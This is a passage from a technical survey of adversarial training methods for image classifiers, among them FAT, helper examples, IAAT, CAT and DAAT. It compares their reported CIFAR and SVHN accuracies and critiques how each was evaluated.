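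Friendly Adversarial Training, helper examples, and a repair for single-step training generate boundary examples by taking the first misclassified image on the attack's path. That image usually lies just past the boundary, though it isn't necessarily the misclassified image closest to the original. The other methods only estimate how close each image is to the boundary, and use that estimate to set the image's budget, weight the image in the loss, or decide whether to attack it at all.

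### Friendly Adversarial Training

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Friendly Adversarial Training (FAT), which keeps the outer loop of PGD training but stops the attack early. FAT treats each image as follows.

1. Start PGD with the usual budget and a limit of $K$ steps, which is 10 in most of the experiments.
2. Before each step, check the network's answer. This costs nothing extra, because PGD has to run the network anyway to get a gradient.
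3. While the answer is right, keep stepping. Once it is wrong, take $\tau$ more steps and stop.
4. Train on the final image with its correct label.

Suppose the network first gets an image wrong after three steps. FAT then trains on the image from step 3 if $\tau=0$ and from step 5 if $\tau=2$. Ordinary PGD training would use the image from step 10. FAT becomes ordinary PGD training when $\tau=K$.

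The step size affects how far the example overshoots the boundary. In the earlier linear example, the point with a margin of 0.3 had a loss of 0.69 on the boundary and 3.53 at the full budget of 1. PGD with steps of 0.25 would cross the boundary on its second step, 0.5 from the original point, where the score is −1 and the loss is 1.31.

FAT behaves like capped DDN training at both extremes. If PGD never fools the network, it runs all its steps and FAT trains on the same example as PGD training would. If the network already misclassifies the clean image and $\tau=0$, FAT trains on the clean image. Between these extremes, DDN uses 100 steps to shorten the alteration, whereas FAT stops at the first one that fools the network, so it never needs more attack steps than PGD training. Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of steps rose during training as the network became harder to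 fool.

### Why examples far past the boundary might do harm

Zhang and colleagues argue that full-budget PGD moves many images far into another class's region, where they mix with that class's images. The network then has to assign different labels to inputs that it represents similarly. They call this the cross-over mixture problem.

To illustrate it, they trained a small network on clean photographs of birds and deer, then plotted the outputs of one of its late layers in two dimensions. The clean birds and deer formed separate groups. After 20 steps of PGD the groups overlapped heavily, and they overlapped much less when PGD stopped at the first error. This is nearly what one would expect from PGD, since an attack that makes a network classify a bird as a deer with high confidence will also tend to make its late-layer outputs resemble those for deer. The plots show that stopping early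 gives milder examples, but not whether the stronger ones damage training.

Zhang and colleagues ran a better test by training CIFAR-10 networks at L-infinity budgets from 0.03 to 0.15 and attacking them all at 8/255, or about 0.031. With PGD training, robust accuracy rose slightly at first, then dropped sharply once the training budget passed 0.06. FAT networks kept more of their clean and robust accuracy at large budgets, although with $\tau=3$ they also declined above 0.09. Ding and colleagues had already prevented a similar collapse by gradually increasing the budget for all images, so FAT's benefit may come from starting with weaker attacks rather than from stopping at the boundary.

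FAT also comes with a theorem. Let $R_{\text{rob}}$ be the share of images that have an error within the budget, and let $X'$ be an altered version of an image $X$ with label $Y$. Then

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)\le\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X),Y)+\mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(f(X'),Y),$$

$$\ell^*=\begin{cases}\min\ell(f(X'),Y)+\rho & \text{if } f(X')\ne Y,\\ \max\ell(f(X'),Y) & \text{if } f(X')=Y,\end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is a small amount by which the wrong class must win. The loss $\ell$ has to be at least 1 on every misclassified image, which is true of cross-entropy after division by $\log 2$. The mildest misclassified example then already contributes at least 1, enough to cover that image's share of the risk. Using the worst example instead gives a larger number and so a looser bound.

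This is correct if the search finds an error whenever one exists, but a tighter bound for one set of weights doesn't imply that training to lower it leads to more robust weights. The basic FAT algorithm also omits the bound's first term, the loss on clean images.

### What FAT gains

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for Wide ResNets at a test budget of about 8/255. "C&W" means PGD using the logit-gap loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Zhang and colleagues took the PGD and TRADES rows from earlier papers and trained the FAT networks themselves.

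| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| FAT, budget 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| FAT, budget 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| TRADES with early stopping, 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| TRADES with early stopping, 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

At the same training budget, FAT is 2 points more accurate than the PGD network on clean images and no less accurate under these attacks. With double the budget, FAT is more robust instead, and its clean accuracy is close to the PGD network's. The benefit is smaller with TRADES. Early stopping at 8/255 raises clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points, and at 16/255 the result is hardly different from plain TRADES.

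In tests with $\tau$ from 0 to 10, clean accuracy kept falling as $\tau$ rose, while robust accuracy levelled off after about $\tau=2$. This suggests that the last several steps of PGD add little to an example's value.

These attacks are weaker than AutoAttack. Yang and Xu trained smaller ResNet-18 networks with both methods and tested them with AutoAttack in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, a 2022 paper proposing a rival method. On CIFAR-10, FAT raised clean accuracy from 84.66% to 88.26% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.66% to 43.28%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits, clean accuracy rose from 92.74% to 93.53%, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.09% to 50.63%.

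The SVHN figure for FAT must be slightly too high, since the same network scored only 49.73% under the C&W attack. Even so, the loss is about 1.4 points, hardly the "severe decline" that Yang and Xu describe. Neither group compared FAT with PGD training at a slightly smaller budget. That would also raise clean accuracy, so part of FAT's gain might be possible without early stopping.

Yang and Xu also measured how far the training examples lay from the clean images, and were surprised to find FAT's examples at the full budget, like those from PGD training. Many images resist the attack and get all ten steps, but the attack should have stopped sooner on others.

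A random start could explain this. Noise drawn from the whole budget will almost certainly move at least one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values by nearly the full amount, so an image can be at nearly the full distance and still be only just misclassified. Zhang's group describes PGD as starting from either a clean or a noisy image. If the start was noisy, FAT's examples were near the boundary in loss, but their L-infinity distance doesn't indicate when the attack stopped.

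### Helper examples beside full-budget ones

FAT replaces the full-budget example with a milder one. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, train on both. They run PGD for its full 10 steps, save the first misclassified image, and add its loss to the loss on the final image. The saved image, which they call a helper example, requires one extra run of the network.

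Hameed and Buesser wanted to offset the loss of clean accuracy that they say two remedies for robust overfitting tend to cause. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images falls when adversarial training goes on too long. The first remedy, temporal ensembling, penalises predictions that differ from a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. The second changes the weights slightly during training to raise the loss on images that the network classifies too easily.

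The table shows averages over five runs with a ResNet-18 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.03% | 48.04% | 55.49% | 25.05% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.11% | 49.99% | 56.43% | 26.19% |
| Temporal ensembling and helpers | 83.99% | 50.17% | 58.78% | 25.99% |
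| Both remedies | 81.06% | 50.67% | 56.60% | 27.08% |
| Both remedies and helpers | 83.71% | 50.38% | 62.50% | 26.57% |

Helper examples add 1.9 to 5.9 points of clean accuracy and change AutoAttack accuracy by half a point or less. On SVHN, they add 0.9 to 2.4 points of clean accuracy and lower AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4. The figures in every row come from the epoch where the network did best on the test images, so they are all slightly optimistic. This comparison is more convincing than the one for FAT because it uses repeated runs, matched networks and AutoAttack.

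Using clean images in the loss instead of helpers also raised clean accuracy, but it lowered robust accuracy. So the helpers seem more useful than the same number of clean images. They don't replace the full-budget examples, though, and the experiment provides no evidence that they could.

### When the full step misses a nearer error

Full-budget examples are too hard in FAT's account, but Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) argue in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* that they can be too easy, because the network may classify an image correctly at the full perturbation distance and still misclassify it at a smaller one.

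Fast adversarial training takes one FGSM step from a random starting point. It can work nearly as well as PGD training until it suddenly fails, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. In one CIFAR-10 run with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under a 7-step PGD attack began to collapse in the 71st of 200 epochs, while accuracy under FGSM went up.

Kim and colleagues examined the line from the clean image to the FGSM example. After the collapse, the network often classified both ends correctly but misclassified a stretch between them. They call this decision boundary distortion. To measure it, they test 100 points on each line and, among images classified correctly at both ends, compute the share with an error in between. When they followed the same kind of training for longer, distortion appeared in the 22nd epoch, exactly when PGD accuracy dropped. Both recovered for a while, and then the network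 collapsed permanently after about the 72nd epoch. Networks trained with two-step PGD or with TRADES showed no distortion.

The repair tests several points along the FGSM direction and trains on the first one that the network misclassifies. Suppose the budget is 8 and the test points are at 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the network first misclassifies at 4 but is right at 8, single-step training uses the example at 8, which has a low loss and does almost nothing to correct the error. The repaired method uses the example at 4. Each test point requires a run of the network but no further gradient.

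With this change, the network avoided the collapse and reached nearly 100% accuracy under 7-step PGD on its training batches. That is strong evidence that the fixed step length contributes to the failure. It is much weaker evidence of robustness on new images, because robust overfitting can leave a network much less robust on new images than on its training images. The fix also searches in only one direction, so it can miss a closer misclassified point in another direction.

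### Budgets that move up and down

The remaining methods run PGD with a separate budget for each image instead of looking for the boundary along the attack's path. This way, they use distance to the boundary without generating boundary examples directly.

Balaji and colleagues, who had used the bird and the deer to argue against a single budget, proposed Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training, or IAAT. It stores a budget $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}$ for each image and tests whether the network can handle a larger one:

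1. Run PGD at $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}+\gamma$. If the network still answers correctly, choose this larger budget.
2. Otherwise, run PGD at $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}$. If the network is right, choose the old budget.
3. If it is wrong there too, choose $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}-\gamma$.
4. Move part of the way to the chosen value: $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}=(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}}+\beta\,\varepsilon_{\text{chosen}}$.

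On CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ was 1.9 on the 0–255 scale and $\beta$ was 0.1. If an image with a budget of 8 survives an attack at 9.9, its budget rises to $0.9\times8+0.1\times9.9=8.19$. If the image fails at 9.9 but survives at 8, its budget stays at 8, and if it fails at both, its budget falls to 7.81. The budget can change by only 0.19 per epoch, so an ambiguous image's budget would take at least 32 epochs to fall from 8 to 2.

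The network then trains on a PGD example within the new budget, or on the clean image if it misclassifies that image. Since the budget follows the largest attack under which the network still classifies the image correctly, these examples tend to lie near the boundary, on either side of it. Each image requires one or two test attacks in addition to the training attack. The main CIFAR runs began with 5 or 10 epochs at a fixed budget of 8, because an untrained network's random predictions make the budgets shrink rapidly. Without this warm-up, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 2 points higher, but accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack was 3 to 5 points lower.

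The average budget was about 11 by the end of training, higher than the usual 8. Images with small budgets looked ambiguous to the researchers, and many turned into another class when altered by 16.

This table compares IAAT with PGD training at a fixed budget of 8, under a 1,000-step PGD attack at the same budget.

| Dataset and network | Clean: PGD | Clean: IAAT | Attacked: PGD | Attacked: IAAT |
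|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |

IAAT is 4 to 9 points more accurate than PGD training on clean images and usually 1 to 3 points less accurate under attack. Elsewhere, the paper gives the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet a clean accuracy of 90.67%, which would reduce that network's gain to 3.8 points. The same network's apparent gain in robustness is doubtful because, when the attack images came from a separately trained copy, its accuracy was 58.20% with IAAT and 62.77% with PGD training.

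Balaji's group also trained PGD networks at every budget from 1 to 8, a control that the FAT comparison lacks, and plotted clean against robust accuracy. The IAAT networks lay above that curve on both versions of CIFAR, so a smaller fixed budget wouldn't have done as well. However, all the white-box attacks were PGD. MMA training, which also gives each image its own budget, looked better under PGD than under AutoAttack, and the same may be true of IAAT.

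On ImageNet, IAAT loses much more at large budgets. A ResNet-50 trained with IAAT reached 62.71% clean accuracy, compared with 50.99% for one trained with PGD at a budget of 16. Under attack, the IAAT network was 5.5 points ahead at a budget of 8, but 4.8 points behind at 12 and 13.1 points behind at 16, where it scored 22.72%. IAAT therefore acts here like training with a smaller budget, and a PGD network trained at 8 would have been a useful comparison. The attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. Both networks would probably do worse in the usual test, where any wrong class counts, because that is easier for the attacker.

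### Customized budgets and softened labels

Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) proposed Customized Adversarial Training (*CAT*), a rule that takes less computation. CAT starts every image at a budget of zero. Each time the image comes up, CAT attacks it at $\varepsilon_i+\eta$, and if the attack fails, the larger value becomes the image's new budget, up to a maximum. The same attack supplies the training example, so CAT takes about as much computation as PGD training.

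The researchers motivate this with a linear example in which both classes have a margin of 1.75. PGD training with a budget of 1 finds nearly the best boundary, but with a budget of 4 it finds a much worse one. CAT with a maximum budget of 4 still finds a good boundary. The researchers also trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 at three budgets and attacked each version with a budget of 0.01. All three versions had above 99% accuracy on training images. On test images, accuracy fell from 69.79% for a training budget of 0.01 to 66.04% for a budget of 0.03, so too large a budget can hurt even when the network fits its training data.

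When an attack succeeds, the 2020 version of *CAT* leaves the image's budget unchanged, while the 2022 conference version, by Cheng, Lei and colleagues, resets it to zero. Both versions attack with a budget $\eta=0.005$ larger than the image's current one, up to a maximum of 8/255, or about 0.031. For example, if an image's budget is 0.020, the next attack uses 0.025. If that attack fails, the budget rises to 0.025 in both versions. If it succeeds, the budget stays at 0.020 under the 2020 rule and drops to 0 under the 2022 rule.

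These rules lead to quite different training. Suppose an image has a fixed margin of 0.012. Under the 2020 rule, its budget climbs to 0.010 and stays there, so every later attack uses 0.015 and ends just past the boundary, which is close to training on boundary examples. Under the 2022 rule, the attacks cycle through 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015, and only the third crosses the boundary. But the 2020 rule can never lower a budget. If the margin later shrinks to 0.003, its attacks remain at 0.015, whereas the 2022 rule's reset lets the image start again.

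CAT also softens the label. If an image lies on the boundary between two classes, Cheng and colleagues argue, a good classifier should give each a probability of one half, and training it to be certain is a mistake. They replace the label $y_i$, which puts all the probability on the correct class, with

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u,$$

where $u$ is a random set of class probabilities and $c=10$. An image with a budget of 0.025 keeps 75% of its original label, and the other 25% is spread at random over all the classes. After a reset, the budget is zero and the label is fully certain again, even though the image has just fooled the network. This fits poorly with the argument for softening.

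On a Wide ResNet, CAT's reported accuracy was 89.61% on clean images, 73.16% under PGD and 71.67% under the C&W attack. The best network in the 2020 lists, which had 70 layers and extra training images, reached only 65.87% under AutoAttack at the same budget. It is more likely that PGD and C&W missed many of CAT's errors than that CAT was a breakthrough.

CAT's own figures support the same conclusion. The VGG-16 network's accuracy was 75.17% under PGD with 1,000 steps and 20 restarts, but 50.08% under C&W, so C&W found errors that PGD missed on at least a quarter of the images. The Wide ResNet's accuracy was nearly the same under both attacks only when the training loss included the logit gap that C&W uses. Without that term, its accuracy was 93.48% on clean images, 73.38% under PGD and 61.88% under C&W. The paper's introduction combines the clean accuracy of the Wide ResNet trained without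 the term with the C&W accuracy of the one trained with it.

The two versions of the paper use different rules for successful attacks, but their Wide ResNet results for the mixed loss are identical to the second decimal place, so it is unclear which rule produced them. The VGG-16 network also scored higher on images altered to fool another network (86.58%) than on clean ones (85.44%), which is odd unless the figures come from different networks.

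An experiment that separates the two parts of CAT is more useful:

| Training, VGG-16 | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at a fixed budget | 80.32% | 36.63% |
| Softened labels only | 80.25% | 43.0% |
| Individual budgets only | 87.91% | 38.59% |
| Both | 84.22% | 75.54% |

Individual budgets alone add 7.6 points on clean images and 2 points under PGD, roughly in line with IAAT. The huge jump in PGD accuracy appears only when individual budgets are combined with softened labels, and it is much larger than the sum of their separate gains. Softened labels discourage a network from separating its logits, which can make the cross-entropy gradient less useful for finding adversarial examples. The clean gain from individual budgets is believable, but there is no AutoAttack test to accompany it.

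Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to protect images near the boundary. For networks that fit all their training data, their bound on test error grows with the average of one over the margin. A margin of 0.1 adds as much to that sum as ten margins of 1, so the smallest margins affect the average most. However, the margin in the bound combines changes to the input with changes to the network's output, and the CAT rule doesn't maximise it directly.

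### Perturbation sizes from a second classifier

IAAT and CAT judge an attack by whether it fools the network in training. Yang and Xu object that this network has adapted to adversarial examples and may misjudge where the natural boundary lies. Their method, Data-Adaptive Adversarial Training or DAAT, adds a second classifier that learns only from clean images. They call it the calibration network, and it measures how far each adversarial example has gone into another class:

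$$s_i=\max_j p_j(x'_i)-p_{y_i}(x'_i).$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that the second classifier gives to class $j$, after dividing its logits by 2 to make it less confident. The image's budget for the next epoch is

$$\varepsilon_i^{\text{new}}=\min\Big(\varepsilon,\;\frac{\rho}{s_i}\,\varepsilon_i^{\text{old}}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the overshoot that the method tolerates and $\varepsilon$ is the usual budget.

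Suppose an image has a budget of 8, $\rho$ is 0.2, and the second classifier gives the image's adversarial version a 60% probability of being a deer and 20% of being a bird, the correct class. Then $s_i=0.4$ and the budget falls to $8\times0.2/0.4=4$. If the next adversarial version has $s_i=0.1$, the budget doubles back to 8. If the second classifier gets an example right, $s_i=0$ and the budget rises to the maximum. So DAAT can halve or double a budget in one epoch, while IAAT would need about 20 epochs to go from 8 to 4.

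The second classifier is only partly independent of the main network. The two share the layers that extract features, and those layers learn from adversarial examples. Only the final part of the second classifier is trained on clean images alone.

Yang and Xu begin with $\rho=0.05$, then raise it to 0.2 at epoch 75 and 0.3 at epoch 90, so the examples get harder late in training. The table gives their ResNet-18 results with a maximum budget of 0.031. MART is a variant of PGD training that puts extra weight on misclassified images.

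| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | SVHN: clean | SVHN: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.66% | 43.66% | 92.74% | 51.09% |
| FAT | 88.26% | 43.28% | 93.53% | 50.63% |
| DAAT | 88.31% | 44.32% | 93.82% | 52.33% |
| TRADES | 81.98% | 49.22% | 88.99% | 50.82% |
| TRADES with DAAT | 83.55% | 49.83% | 90.28% | 50.59% |
| MART | 80.67% | 49.73% | 89.91% | 50.12% |
| MART with DAAT | 83.87% | 49.82% | 92.16% | 50.66% |

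DAAT improves clean accuracy by 1.1 to 3.7 points in all six comparisons with the method it modifies. Accuracy against AutoAttack rises in five, by at most slightly more than a point, and falls slightly in the other. On CIFAR-10, DAAT has practically the same clean accuracy as FAT, and its robust accuracy is a point higher. DAAT's inventors ran these experiments themselves, but they used AutoAttack and trained all the methods on the same kind of network.

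Allowing individual budgets up to 1.25 times the usual maximum gave 86.93% clean accuracy and 51.72% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 88.31% and 48.89% for the standard version. Some images can evidently use a larger budget, as the average budget of 11 in IAAT also suggested.

The theoretical argument for DAAT is weaker than the measurements. It uses two classes whose images form clouds of the same stretched shape. The best boundary depends on that shape, but Yang and Xu derive that adversarial training treats the clouds as round and so tilts the boundary the wrong way. Their formula for the resulting classifier doesn't contain the budget. With a budget close to zero, adversarial training is almost ordinary training and ought to find almost the best boundary, so the result can't hold as stated for every budget. More plausibly, the boundary in their plots gets worse as the budget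 grows from 1 to 3 to 5.

### Weighting images or choosing which to attack

A method can also leave the budget unchanged and vary each image's weight in the loss. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) counts the PGD steps needed to fool the network on each image and gives more weight to images that need fewer. FAT uses the same count to decide when to stop PGD, but GAIRAT uses it only to set the weights, not to produce boundary examples.

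The step count is a rough measure of distance. With steps of 0.007 and a budget of 0.031, as in some of the FAT experiments, five steps from the clean image can reach the limit. Two images that fool the network at steps 6 and 10 may therefore both be at the full distance, and in that case the difference in their step counts reflects how hard the search was.

Selective Adversarial Training attacks only some of the images. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) compute each clean image's logit margin $m$, the correct logit minus the best wrong one, and choose a quarter of every batch at random with probabilities proportional to $1/|m|$. (A small constant prevents division by zero.) For three images with logit margins of 0.1, 1 and 5, the chances of being picked first are 89%, 9% and 2%. The chosen images get ordinary full-budget PGD, and the loss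 also includes the clean version of every image in the batch. The method saves computation by attacking mostly images close to the boundary, but it doesn't make boundary examples.

DeepFool estimates an image's distance from the boundary by dividing the gap between logits by the length of that gap's gradient, but this rule uses only the gap. Two images with a gap of 1 and gradient lengths of 0.5 and 5 lie about 2 and 0.2 from the boundary, yet they have the same chance of being picked. Because the rule takes the gap's absolute value, it also rarely picks images that the network gets badly wrong, much as MMA training leaves misclassified images unaltered.

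| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| PGD on every image | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| PGD on a random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| PGD on a quarter chosen by logit margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |

Choosing images by margin gave accuracy under attack 10 points higher than choosing them at random, and 2 points higher than attacking every image during training. These results are surprisingly good, but there are reasons for caution. The attack used for testing may have been weak, because the undefended network kept 11.55% accuracy, while the undefended CIFAR-10 networks tested by Balaji and colleagues and by Yang and Xu fell to zero at about the same budget. Attacking a random quarter of the images also gave lower clean accuracy than attacking all of them, although milder training would be expected to raise it. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack in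 their set-up but report no results from it.

Training time fell by a smaller proportion than the number of attacks. With 10 PGD steps, attacking a quarter of the images should cut the gradient computations per image from 11 to about 3.75. Measured training time on CIFAR-10 fell by only 22%, from 255.62 minutes to 198.53, although Ye and colleagues describe the speedup as nearly twofold.
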